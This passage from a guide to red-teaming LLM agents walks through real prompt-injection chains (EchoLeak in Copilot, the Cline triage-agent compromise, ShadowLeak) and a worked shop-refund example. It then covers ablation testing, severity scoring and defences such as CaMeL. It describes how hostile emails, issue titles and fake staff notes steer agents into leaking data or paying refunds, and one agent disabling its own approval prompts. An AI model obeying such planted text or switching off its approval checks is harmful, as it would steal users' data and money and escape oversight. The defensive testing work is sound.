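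The email got past the classifier because it never mentioned AI and its instructions seemed meant for the recipient. The link filter recognised the usual Markdown links, with the address right after the link text, but missed links with the address on a separate line. The content security policy blocked images from unknown servers, so the researchers went through the permitted domains until they found one whose service would make the request for them.

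Five of these six tests don't involve Copilot's main model. They are easy to list in hindsight, but none of them alone would have shown that an outsider could steal anything. Someone testing only the Teams service would have found that it fetches web pages, which sounds harmless.

Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers and published an advisory in June 2025. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the advisory, which states that customers need to do nothing and that nobody had exploited the flaw. It describes the flaw only as "AI command injection" and an information leak, without identifying which controls failed. GCVE (2025) lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NIST. The scores differ partly because Microsoft judged that the flaw affected resources beyond the vulnerable component, while NIST did not.

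Willison (2025), a programmer who tracks prompt injection, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He attributes the danger to the combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. A tester can quickly check for all three, which is useful but doesn't show which control to examine.

### What an analysis on paper can't settle

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) maps eight defences against the steps of the attack. Reddy and Gujral expect four of them to stop a leak that needs no click from the user: a list of permitted web addresses, a strict content security policy, a relay that loads only approved images, and human approval. They expect the other four to fail, including rules about output format and searching only internal sources by default.

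The mapping is theoretical because Reddy and Gujral worked from public information and ran no experiments, although their paper refers once to "our tests". Some of the entries are also doubtful. They list internal-only search as failing to stop the leak, but write elsewhere that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses outside emails to answer questions about internal projects. The second statement is more convincing, because a model that never receives the email can't follow its instructions. A strict content security policy would help only if its allowlist excluded the Teams service, since Microsoft's policy already blocked the attacker's own server.

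An outside researcher can't switch off parts of Copilot to settle such questions. A tester working for the product's owner can.

### A coding agent with a different order of layers

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. In December 2025, its developers added a second agent, built on Claude, to sort incoming bug reports on the software platform GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report and so start the agent. Security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, described how a hostile report could lead to a malicious release of Cline:

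1. Workflow: the software copied the report's title into the model's prompt, and the developers had given the agent a tool for running commands.
2. Model: Claude followed an instruction in the title to install a software package.
3. Application: the installation ran the attacker's code on the machine that hosted the agent.
4. Application: that code replaced files in the project's build cache, a store that several automated jobs shared.
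5. Application: the nightly release job loaded the altered files, which gave the attacker its publishing credentials.
6. Application: those credentials could also publish Cline's regular releases.

In EchoLeak, the hostile text had to get past a classifier and be relevant to a search before it reached the model, whereas in Cline it went straight into the prompt. EchoLeak's data left when the product displayed the reply. In Cline, after the model's one mistake, the attack continued through conventional build software. The last steps happened hours later without a model, so a trace of the bug-sorting agent would have ended before the release job began.

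Khan tested the start of the chain in a copy of the project. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the command on every attempt, but he doesn't say how many he made. He didn't test the later steps on Cline's real release system, though he found signs that somebody had tampered with its cache around the start of February 2026. On February 17, an unknown party used a stolen token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which was available for about eight hours. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the only change was that the tool also installed a legitimate program nobody had asked for. Khan considers the bug-sorting agent the most obvious way in for whoever tampered with the cache, but he couldn't confirm that they used it.

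### Changing one component at a time

A tester who has found a working attack can trace it like this:

1. Fix the configuration. Save the versions of the model, prompts, tool definitions, guardrail and back ends, along with the permissions and the contents of the search index. Restore the same databases before every run.
2. Reproduce the whole chain with many different attack texts. For every run, use the trace and the back-end logs to record the last link that the attack reached.
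3. Calculate the success rate of the whole chain and of each link, counting only the runs that reached that link.
4. Change one component, run the same texts again, and then put the component back. Useful changes are another model, a stub model, the guardrail switched off, a tool permission removed, and output displayed in a safe form.
5. Record where each changed chain stopped, and whether the change ended the attack or only made it rarer.
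6. If a change made no difference, look for a second route around that component and change both together.

Suppose the kitchen shop has added a guardrail that screens tickets, and now pays small refunds as store credit to the account that filed the ticket. An update to the refund service has removed the ownership check that worked in the stub test. A thief files tickets about strangers' orders and includes a fake staff note in each, stating that the order was a gift and that its recipient may claim the refund. The system prompt limits refunds to the customer's own orders, but nothing else enforces this.

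The tester files 1,000 tickets, each with a different text. The guardrail blocks 700 and misses 300. The model requests the refund in 24 of those 300 runs, or 8%, and the refund service pays all 24. Invented results for the changes might look like this:

| Change | Refunds per 1,000 tickets | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | The starting rate is 2.4% |
| Another model | 6 | The rate depends on the model |
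| Stub model that always requests the refund | 300 | Nothing after the model stops the request |
| Guardrail off | 220 | The guardrail stops 196 of 220 attacks that would otherwise work |
| Permission to use the refund tool removed | 0 | The attack needs this tool, but so do honest refunds |
| Replies displayed as plain text | 24 | The display has no part in this attack |
| Ownership check restored | 0 | The check closes this path |

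Making the display safe changes nothing here, but it would have stopped EchoLeak's image from loading. Even for data leaks, whether it helps depends on how the data leaves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive data in the user's inbox and visit the attacker's website with that data in the URL. The agent made the request from the service's own servers, so a content security policy in the user's browser would not have stopped it. A tester who tests only the display could wrongly conclude that there is no leak.

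As in the model tests, zero successes mean little if the original success rate was low. If the rate is still 2.4%, 100 runs will show no successes about 9% of the time, and the tester would need 124 runs to bring this below 5%. When testing the refund service, the tester can avoid this problem by switching off the guardrail and using the stub, so that every run reaches the service. A few runs are then enough to show whether the ownership check works.

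Switching to another model often lowers an attack's success rate without breaking the attack chain. The Stack reports that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tried attacks on the Copilot Chat coding assistant with different models. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant, but he could still trick it reliably.

### Necessary links and links that only raise the rate

A link is *necessary* if removing it, and changing nothing else, always stops the attack. Other features of an attack only affect how often it works.

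For EchoLeak to work, the email had to enter the model's context, the model had to follow the email's instructions, and the attacker needed a way to get the data out. The email's unusual length only made success more likely. Copilot retrieves text that resembles the employee's question, so a short email could have worked if the employee happened to ask about its topic, but it would rarely have entered the context. The researchers therefore wrote a long email that repeated the attack under many headings, such as holiday leave and staff training. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technique of adding search results to a model's context.

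The researchers also considered inserting random misspellings so that copies of the text would look different to the search system. In a test with an OpenAI embedding model, this lowered the similarity between a text and its altered copy to as little as 0.7. They didn't know how Copilot's search worked, so they used the headings instead. Ravia reports that the headings made Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics but doesn't give a rate.

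Another instruction told the reader never to refer to the email, so that Copilot wouldn't cite it. This hid the cause from the employee but wasn't needed for the leak. Hiding an attack can also make it less reliable. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes an attack on another coding agent. The agent edited a settings file to turn off its own approval prompts, then ran commands. Making the instructions invisible worked several times in the demonstration but often made the attack very unreliable.

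Whether a step in the attack is necessary depends on which outcome the tester is considering. The automatic image was necessary for a leak without a click. Without it, the attacker could still use a link and hope the employee clicked it. A tester who records only whether data left might conclude that the image was irrelevant, although removing it would have protected every employee who didn't click.

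Testing one change at a time also misses cases where the attack can use either of two components. Before the researchers found the Teams service, they had found a SharePoint service that could make the outside request, but only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. If the employee accepts, the attack still works when the tester removes only one of the services. The tester has to remove both to learn that the attack needs at least one of them.

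A loss can have several necessary causes. In the shop's attack, a perfect guardrail, a model that never obeyed the note, or a working ownership check would each have prevented all 24 refunds. Because each failure was necessary for the entire loss, the test results give no basis for assigning 50% of the blame to the model and 30% to the refund service. The ownership check is the only one of the three that the shop can fully rely on, which matters when choosing a lasting fix, but the other two failures were still causes.

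### The arithmetic of the shop's chain

The chance that one ticket succeeds is

$$P(\text{passes the guardrail}) \times P(\text{model obeys} \mid \text{passes}) \times P(\text{service pays} \mid \text{request})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". With the shop's figures, this comes to $0.30 \times 0.08 \times 1 = 0.024$, or 2.4%. Over 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

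$$1 - (1 - 0.024)^{100} \approx 0.91$$

The tester saw only 24 successes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 3.5%. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be between about 80% and 97%.

If a better prompt halves the model's rate to 4%, the rate for the whole chain falls to 1.2%. Over 100 tries, the thief still has about a 70% chance of at least one success. Restoring the ownership check makes the last factor zero for any order that isn't his, so the rate for the whole chain is zero whatever the other two rates are. The check closes only this path, and a customer could still get a refund for their own undamaged goods.

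Microsoft similarly advises developers to combine probabilistic defences with deterministic ones, such as this check. But deterministic defences can fail too. In EchoLeak, Copilot's link filter, which was presumably deterministic, failed every time on a form of link that its developers hadn't covered. The tester should therefore try the restored ownership check with every type of refund request that the service accepts.

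### Why the 8% must come from tickets that passed

Measuring the guardrail and the model separately and multiplying the results can give a badly wrong answer, because the guardrail changes the mix of attacks that reaches the model.

With the guardrail off, the model obeyed 220 of the 1,000 tickets, or 22%. Multiplying this by the 30% of tickets that pass the guardrail gives 6.6%, almost three times the true rate of 2.4%. The estimate is too high because the model obeyed 28% of the tickets the guardrail would have blocked (196 of 700) but only 8% of those it would have missed (24 of 300). The most forceful notes may have been both easier to detect and more effective.

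Multiplying the two rates can also give too low an estimate. Suppose the model had obeyed the same 24 of the 300 missed tickets but only 6 of the 700 blocked ones. Its overall rate would be 3%, and multiplying this by 30% would give 0.9%, less than half the true rate. A guardrail that catches mostly clumsy attacks would have this effect, because the attacks it misses are more likely to work on the model.

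The tester should therefore save the contexts of the 300 tickets that passed and measure the model's rate on those. He can then replay them with little effort when the model changes. If the guardrail changes, he needs a new set, because different tickets will pass. Likewise, if the refund service had a partial check, he would have to measure that last factor on the requests the model actually made.

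### When a thief reuses one text

The 91% figure assumes 100 independent tries. If a thief sends the same text 100 times, the tries aren't independent, because a typical classifier gives identical text the same score each time. If the guardrail blocks the text on one ticket, it will block it on every later ticket too.

Suppose the guardrail is fully consistent, each text has a 30% chance of passing, and the model obeys each text that passes 8% of the time, independently on every try. The thief's chances then depend on how he uses his 100 tickets:

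| How he uses 100 tickets | Chance of at least one refund |
|---|---|
| 100 different texts, once each | 91% |
| 10 texts, 10 times each | 84% |
| One text, 100 times | 30% |
| One text that he knows gets past the guardrail, 100 times | Almost 100% |

For the second row, each text has a chance of $0.30 \times (1 - 0.92^{10}) \approx 0.17$ of working at least once in ten tries, so the chance that at least one of ten texts works is $1 - 0.83^{10}$, or about 84%. The average rate per ticket is 2.4% in each of the first three rows. The last thief does better because he learns from the replies. If a blocked ticket gets a different reply from one the assistant has processed, he needs only about three texts on average to find one that passes.

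Halving the model's rate would hardly hinder a thief who can tell which tickets the guardrail blocked. His chance of success over 100 tickets would drop from almost 100% to 98%, so the 70% figure for the halved rate is too low in his case.

Reusing a text also distorts the tester's own measurements, as it did in the model tests. If he had sent one text 1,000 times, he would have measured a rate of either about 8% or exactly zero, depending on whether that text passed, instead of 2.4%.

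### Closing each part as low risk

Suppose the shop sends each of the three weaknesses to the team responsible for it. The guardrail team replies that no classifier is perfect and that blocking 70% meets its target. The AI developers say the model only writes requests and can't move money. The payments team considers the missing ownership check minor because customers can't contact its service directly. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but if the shop closes all three findings on that basis, a thief with 100 tickets still has a 91% chance of a refund.

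Real chains contain weaknesses like these. Varonis (2026), a data security company, found another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It combined a prompt injection flaw with two conventional web flaws to steal emails and security codes after a single click. Varonis notes that each flaw "might seem manageable" individually. In Cline's case, Willison (2026) points out that the bug-sorting job had no access to the publishing credentials, which limited the damage an injection could do. But the job used the same cache key as the release job, which removed that limit. A reviewer who examined only the agent's permissions would have missed the shared key.

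To avoid this error, the tester can also record what an attacker needs to exploit each weakness and what he gains from it. An attacker needs only a customer account to exploit the guardrail's misses and get hostile text to the model. With that text, he can exploit the model's 8% failure rate to produce a refund request of his choosing. With that request, he can exploit the missing check to get money paid out. When one weakness provides what another requires, the tester should exploit them together before anyone closes either finding.

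### Blaming the model for whatever it touched

The model appears in all 24 traces of a successful theft, but this doesn't make it the cause, because it also appears in every trace of an honest refund. Its output is the first visible sign of trouble, so the finding is easily filed as "prompt injection" and assigned to whoever looks after the model. The component changes are better evidence of the cause. In the stub run, the refund service would pay for any stranger's order, and switching to a much better model would not change that.

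Official labels can encourage the same mistake. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the weakness type in EchoLeak's public record changed in February 2026 from command injection to a broader category, which covers any failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses. The new category fits the unfiltered link better, but the Teams developers still couldn't tell from it that their service needed attention.

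Cline's case shows what a team can miss by concentrating on the AI component. According to Rizwan, the developers removed the bug-sorting agent within 30 minutes of Khan's public disclosure on February 9 and began replacing their credentials. However, they deleted the wrong publishing token, so the exposed one still worked, and the management page they used to check their work showed no active tokens. The unauthorised release came eight days later, even though the agent was already gone.

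## Rating, assigning, fixing and retesting findings

If Cline's developers had tried to use the exposed token, they would have learned that it still worked. The kitchen shop likewise needs to test the fixes to its refund chain, which pays a thief on about 24 of every 1,000 tickets. First it has to decide how urgent the problem is and who should fix which part.

### How CVSS treats an attack that usually fails

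Most security teams rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts multiple-choice answers into a number from 0 to 10. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), published by FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports incident response teams, describes the current version. The *base score* covers how an attacker reaches the flaw, what he needs first, and what he can damage in a reasonable worst case.

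The base score has no field for a success rate. Attack Complexity records whether the attacker has to get around a defence, and FIRST says it does not relate to the number of attempts. Attack Requirements has only the values "None" and "Present", and "Present" includes attacks that the attacker may have to launch several times. A prompt injection that works once in 40 tries therefore gets the same value as one that works once in 40,000.

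For the refund chain, reasonable answers are:

| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | The thief uses the public web form |
| Attack Complexity | Low | He can simply file more tickets |
| Attack Requirements | Present | He may need many tries |
| Privileges Required | None | Anyone can open a customer account, and FIRST doesn't count accounts that attackers can give themselves |
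| User Interaction | None | Nobody else has to do anything |
| Integrity impact | Low | He causes a limited number of small, wrong payments |
| All other impacts | None | No data leaks and nothing stops working |

These give a score of 6.3, in the Medium band. An assessor could argue that the guardrail makes Attack Complexity High, but the score would still be 6.3. If every ticket succeeded, Attack Requirements would change to None and the score would rise to 6.9, which is also Medium. If the assessor instead rated the integrity impact High, the score would be 8.2. The assessor's opinion of how much the wrong payments matter can therefore change the score about three times as much as an increase in the success rate from 2.4% to 100%.

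FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* recommends adjusting base scores with threat metrics, which reflect whether attackers are already using the flaw, and environmental metrics, which reflect the system's importance and existing defences. The shop should use both, but neither includes a success rate. FIRST also excludes monetary losses from CVSS, and the shop loses only money in this case.

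### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS base score and adds points for what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version in March, and Spektion, a security vendor, describes it as early-stage. The formula is

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left(B + (10-B)\cdot\frac{F}{10}\cdot T\right)\cdot M$$

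- $B$ is the CVSS base score.
- $F$ is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include autonomy, tools, memory and the ability to change its own code.
- $T$ depends on how far attackers have got: 1.00 for a flaw that they are exploiting, 0.97 for one with a working demonstration, and 0.50 for a theoretical one.
- $M$ is 1.00 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation.

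The support assistant pays refunds without approval, takes its direction from ordinary language and behaves unpredictably, so it gets 1 for each of these factors. It gets 0.5 each for its narrow set of tools, its limited use of context, its partly traceable decisions and its memory, which lasts only for one ticket. It has a fixed identity, works alone and can't modify itself, so the other three factors are 0. The sum is 5, and

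$$6.3 + 3.7 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 0.97 \approx 8.1$$

This score is High if the assessor uses the default $M$ of 1.00. If he counts the guardrail as partial mitigation, the score is 6.7, or Medium. OWASP tells readers to compare bands instead of decimals, so the rating depends on whether he counts a guardrail that misses 30% of hostile tickets as partial mitigation.

AIVSS doesn't use the success rate either. Its closest equivalent is the factor for unpredictable behaviour, which raises the score. This is somewhat reasonable, because unpredictable agents are harder to defend, but the factor doesn't distinguish an attack that nearly always works from one that nearly always fails.

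Adding points to scores that are already high also pushes them together. In the first eight of OWASP's ten worked examples, the CVSS scores run from 5.8 to 9.4, and three are Critical. The AIVSS scores for the same examples run from 8.9 to 10.0, and seven are Critical. A team deciding what to fix first would learn more from the CVSS scores. OWASP acknowledges that AIVSS scores provide only a ranking, and it is working on a companion method that uses decision trees.

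The mitigation factor can leave a fixed finding with too high a score. Even the strongest mitigation removes only a third of the score, because OWASP considers some residual risk from agents unavoidable and sets a floor of 0.67, which it calls provisional. With the ownership check restored, the refund chain would still score 5.4, although the check closes that path completely. The shop should close a finding like this after a successful retest instead of rescoring it.

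### Microsoft's classification

Microsoft (2023) announced a severity classification for AI systems that adds to its existing rules for rating flaws and uses categories instead of a formula. A prompt injection is Critical if it requires no action from the victim and lets an attacker steal the victim's data or perform privileged actions on their behalf. It is Important if the victim has to click. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft treats the case as a content issue and assesses it separately.

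The refund chain is probably Critical under these rules, since the thief claims refunds on strangers' orders and the strangers don't have to do anything. The teapot attack is harder to classify because the customer gets a refund on his own undamaged order, without touching another user's data or acting for another user. Read literally, the table has no security rating for this attack, although the shop loses $45. Microsoft wrote the table for its own products, where the victim is usually another customer. A company whose agent spends the company's own money needs to add a row for attacks that take that money.

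| System | Refund chain at 2.4% | The same chain if every try worked |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 base score | 6.3, Medium | 6.9, Medium |
| AIVSS 0.8, default mitigation | 8.1, High | 8.4, High |
| Microsoft | Probably Critical | Probably Critical |

Microsoft says it also considers ease of exploitation, but the table doesn't specify how. Its rules for Windows are more useful for chains. If a flaw combines with intended behaviour to produce a more serious kind of flaw, Microsoft rates it as the more serious kind. Under that rule, the shop's payments team couldn't rate the missing ownership check as minor on the grounds that customers never contact the refund service directly, since the assistant is meant to contact it for them.

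### Severity and likelihood together

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, uses a better rating structure from safety engineering. She rates severity and likelihood separately and gives each likelihood level a numerical range. "Occasional", for example, means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

The refund chain's 2.4% chance per ticket falls in that range, but a thief who files 100 different tickets has a 91% chance of at least one refund, which is far above it. Safety engineers can often count how many times a machine runs, but a thief chooses how many times to try. A likelihood therefore needs a stated number of tries, and the best one for the shop is the number an attacker can make before somebody stops him.

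That number depends on how soon the shop detects the attack. If the shop gets an alert after ten tickets from one account about other people's orders, and staff suspend the account at once, the thief's chance of a refund from that account falls from 91% to about 22%. OWASP likewise asks testers to consider the response time when an attack triggers an alert. The thief can open more accounts, though, so the shop would also need a way to link them.

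A finding's severity also depends on the harm, which the rate doesn't measure. OWASP's factors for agents include whether the damage is reversible, and OWASP warns against dismissing rare, high-impact outcomes. On average, 100 tickets earn the thief at most $120 in store credit, which the shop can cancel if it notices in time. An attack that leaked customers' addresses at the same 2.4% rate would be much more urgent, because the shop couldn't undo the leak.

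### What reward programmes accept

A vulnerability reward programme pays outsiders who report flaws in a company's products. Its rules are a practical guide to assigning findings, because the company has to decide which reports go to its security engineers and which go to the people who train or moderate its models.

Google used to distinguish security vulnerabilities from abuse risks by the kind of remedy they needed. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describes a security vulnerability as a loophole that needs a fix, and an *abuse risk* as often part of a useful feature that needs protection against large-scale misuse. The refund chain contains one of each. A programmer can fix the vulnerability by adding the missing ownership check. The abuse risk is the model's tendency to follow plausible text, which it also relies on to handle tickets.

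Google later created a separate programme for AI. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, its most serious category is an attack that changes a victim's account or data with a clear security impact. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $20,000 for these attacks and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. One panel now reviews all reports and pays the highest amount allowed by either the abuse table or the security table, so reporters don't lose money by choosing the wrong label.

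Google's original AI bug bounty rules excluded jailbreaks. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that jailbreaks typically affect only the attacker's own session and that it is hard to tell whether two of them are duplicates. The first reason makes sense for a chatbot but doesn't apply to the support assistant, where a thief can take the shop's money from within his own session.

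OpenAI has separate bug bounty programmes for security and safety. The safety programme accepts problems that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, and the two teams can pass reports to each other, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The safety programme covers third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent, but the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Digital Applied, a digital agency, notes that jailbreaks without a demonstrable effect on safety or abuse don't qualify.

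The 50% rule keeps reviewers from spending time on chance results, but it would be a poor severity threshold for the shop. The refund chain's success rate is far below 50%, yet most thieves who file 100 tickets would succeed at least once. Reviewers can also easily misjudge from a small test whether an attack meets the threshold, because six successes in ten tries are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

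Anthropic has paid for some of the jailbreaks that Google excluded. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, which get past its classifiers on a wide range of dangerous questions. It has also had trouble separating model behaviour from security. In October 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, reported that hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account. Anthropic first closed the report as a model safety issue outside the scope of its security programme, but then said that such data theft was in scope.

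| Company | Goes to security | Goes elsewhere or earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Changes to a victim's account or data; data theft | Jailbreaks, under the original AI rules |
| Microsoft | Injection that steals another user's data or acts for that user | Injection that only changes the output; extraction of the system prompt |
| OpenAI | Conventional vulnerabilities | Reliable hijacking of agents goes to the safety programme; harmless jailbreaks earn nothing |
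| Anthropic | Data theft through its products | Universal jailbreaks went to a separate programme |

All four companies treat a hijacked agent more seriously when it harms someone other than the person typing. Companies revise these rules often, so a tester should reread them before reporting a finding.

### Findings between the provider and the shop

These programmes cover each company's own products. If the shop reports the refund chain to the model's provider, the provider can reasonably answer that it doesn't run the refund service and that its model behaved as models sometimes do. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* shows an entry from the public catalogue of software weaknesses that also places the fault in the product, specifically in how it builds its prompts. It lists 19 vulnerabilities of this type, including one from October 2026 that GitLab fixed by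 releasing new versions of its own software.

That entry is right about who can act, but its wording suggests that a well-built prompt would let the model separate instructions from data. No known prompt layout does this reliably. Rewriting the prompt therefore won't remove the weakness, and the shop can't make the provider responsible for its losses.

Telling the provider is still worthwhile if an attack gets past the provider's filter, works in many unrelated contexts, or succeeds more often with a new model version. The report should contain the shortest context that reproduces the behaviour, the model version, the number of tries and the success rate, with no customer data. The shop should not wait for an answer before fixing its own parts.

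Inside the shop, the payments team, the AI developers and the guardrail team each get a task, but one named person should be responsible for the whole chain. That person closes the finding only after a joint retest. Otherwise, all three teams can finish their tasks without anyone checking whether a thief still gets paid.

### What a fix can do at each layer

Training and filters make attacks succeed less often. When the tester switched the support assistant to another model, refunds to the thief fell from 24 to 6 per 1,000 tickets. A stricter guardrail would also help, but it would block some honest customers. If the shop receives 500 honest tickets a day and the stricter setting stops 4% of them, 20 customers a day have to wait for staff.

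Changing the workflow can remove an attack path. For example, ordinary code could give the model a numbered list of the logged-in customer's own orders and let it choose only from that list. The model could then not request a refund on a stranger's order through the loop, however persuasive the ticket was. But staff would have to handle claims from people who really did receive a broken kettle as a gift.

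The ownership check in the refund service has the same effect and the same downside, but it also covers requests that don't come through the loop. The application can also limit losses from attacks that nobody has thought of. If the shop caps automatic refunds at $500 a day and sends the rest to staff, it can lose at most $500 a day through automatic refunds, including to customers who falsely claim that a teapot is damaged. The cap also makes honest customers wait longer on busy days.

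OWASP recommends checking what contributes most to the AIVSS score before choosing a fix. If most of the score comes from the agent's abilities rather than the software flaw, it advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because a patch would change little. In the refund chain, most of the score comes from the flaw, so the patch should come first.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which removed every successful attack and every completed task in the AgentDyn tests, is the best-known attempt to secure an agent through its workflow. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It works as follows:

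1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. It never sees emails, web pages or other outside text.
2. A second model reads the outside text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against rules that the developers have written. A rule might forbid sending a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

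Hostile text can still change a value, but it can't add a step to the program. With this protection, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens in a typical task.

The 77% on AgentDojo and the 0% on AgentDyn are both fair results, since all of AgentDyn's tasks require the agent to change its plan and few of AgentDojo's do. A shop could estimate the effect on its own tickets by counting how many follow a fixed sequence. Most kettle refunds do, but a ticket about a broken glass doesn't if the assistant has to read a help article to learn that it must ask for a photo.

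CaMeL also trusts the user's request, but the shop's user may be the thief. The shop would therefore have to write the refund program itself and treat the ticket as untrusted text. A model would then extract the order number and the reason for the claim, and a rule would check that the customer owns the order. This would stop the claims on strangers' orders, but a customer could still lie about the teapot, and the program would run as intended with a false reason.

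CaMeL's protection depends on how good its rules are, as Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. Someone has to write and maintain the rules, and if the system asks users to approve too many exceptions, they may stop reading the requests. CaMeL doesn't try to prevent attacks that only change the wording of an answer, such as by making a summary misleading.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, is a design rule instead of a program. It lists three properties:

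- The agent processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent should have at most two of these three in one session. If it needs all three, it should act only under supervision, such as human approval.

The support assistant has all three, since it reads tickets, looks up orders and pays refunds. The shop could have staff approve every refund, but at two minutes each, 200 refunds a day would take almost seven hours. It would take less staff time to split the assistant into one part that reads tickets and fills in a form with fixed fields, and another that pays refunds but never sees free text. The fields still contain the customer's claims, so the second part also needs the ownership check.

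The rule's main advantage is that it is quick to apply at the design stage. Meta published no measurement of how many attacks the rule prevents, so it can't be compared with CaMeL on protection. Willison objected that Meta's diagram labelled agents with only the first and third properties "safe", and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". His objection is sound, because an agent that reads tickets and posts public answers can send customers to a fraudster's phone number without using any private data.

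For the refund chain, the shop should restore the ownership check first, because it takes little work and closes the path completely. It should then add a daily limit. Redesigning the workflow would take longer and is more worthwhile if the shop plans to give the assistant more tools. A better model or guardrail also helps, but the shop shouldn't rely on either to protect its money.

### What the report should contain

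A reader should be able to repeat each test and see how far its result extends. The entry for the refund chain might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | A customer can obtain store credit for a stranger's order by filing a ticket with a false staff note |
| Configuration | Versions of the model, system prompt, tool definitions, guardrail and refund service; sampling settings; permissions; date of the copied search index |
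| Tries | 1,000 tickets, each with a different text, from one customer account |
| Result | 24 refunds, or 2.4% (95% interval 1.6% to 3.5%) |
| Chain | The guardrail passed 300 of 1,000; the model requested a refund in 24 of those 300 (8%, interval about 5% to 12%); the service paid 24 of 24 |
| Judge | Code that compares the refund table before and after each run; a person checked 50 runs, including all 24 successes, and found no errors |
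| Component changes | Restoring the ownership check stopped every refund; safe display of replies changed nothing |
| Severity | CVSS base score 6.3, with its vector; store credit of up to $50 per success |
| Not tested | Staff accounts; tickets in other languages; text in courier status messages |

The interval on the last link would be misleading by itself, because a payment in 24 of 24 tries is statistically compatible with a service that refuses one request in ten. The tester has read the code and knows it contains no ownership check, so he should report that instead of an interval.

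If a language model judged the results, the report should give the judge's version and prompt, its sensitivity and specificity on labelled replies of the same kind, and the attack success rate before and after correcting for the judge's errors. It should also show the success rate next to the share of honest tickets the assistant handled correctly.

FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to publish its vector too, the string that records the value chosen for each metric. It also asks for a label showing which metric groups went into the score. For the refund chain, the labeled score is "CVSS-B 6.3" and the vector is `CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:N/VC:N/VI:L/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`. A reader who thinks the integrity impact is High can then see from `VI:L` that it was rated Low.

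The report should begin by stating which layers the team tested, how deeply, and what it left out. "No serious findings" means little if the team never called the payment service directly. The team should keep some of its attack texts out of the report, because it will need some that the developers haven't seen.

### Why blocking the reported text isn't a fix

Suppose the developers respond to the finding by blocking every ticket that contains the phrase "the recipient may claim the refund". They file the 24 successful tickets again, and none of them works. A thief can still get past the new rule by writing "the person who received it is owed the money".

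Repeating the successful tickets is a weak test even when the developers have sincerely attempted a general fix, because those 24 texts succeeded partly by luck. If the model has an 8% chance of obeying any text that passes the guardrail, refiling the 24 tickets without any fix would produce only about two refunds, with a 14% chance of none.

A proper retest has more parts:

1. File the original tickets again, several times each. A success shows at once that the fix has failed.
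2. Test the changed component directly. For the ownership check, the stub model requests refunds on strangers' orders in every form that the service accepts.
3. Run new attack texts that the developers haven't seen, and let a tester adapt some of them to the fix, with a stated number of tries.
4. File honest tickets, including some that resemble the attack. A customer who received a broken kettle as a gift should reach a member of staff instead of getting a flat refusal.
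5. Run the whole chain again, since a fix in one place can open another path. If staff now handle gift claims, the thief's next target is the staff.

For the ownership check, the second part gives the strongest evidence and takes about an hour. A better prompt or guardrail can't be tested as directly, so the evidence has to come from comparing rates.

### How many tries a comparison needs

To compare two success rates, the tester chooses how often he will accept a false alarm and how often he wants to detect a real change. The usual choices are a 5% significance level and 80% power. If the old rate is $p_1$, the new one is $p_2$ and their average is $\bar p$, each version needs about

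$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent tries. For a fall from 10% to 5%, this comes to about 435 per version, or 870 in total. With 100 tries per version, the tester would have only about a 27% chance of detecting that change, and a failure to find a difference would mean very little.

| Change in the true rate | Tries per version |
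|---|---|
| 10% to 2% | About 140 |
| 10% to 5% | About 435 |
| 8% to 4% | About 555 |
| 3% to 1% | About 770 |
| 2.4% to 1.2% | About 1,930 |

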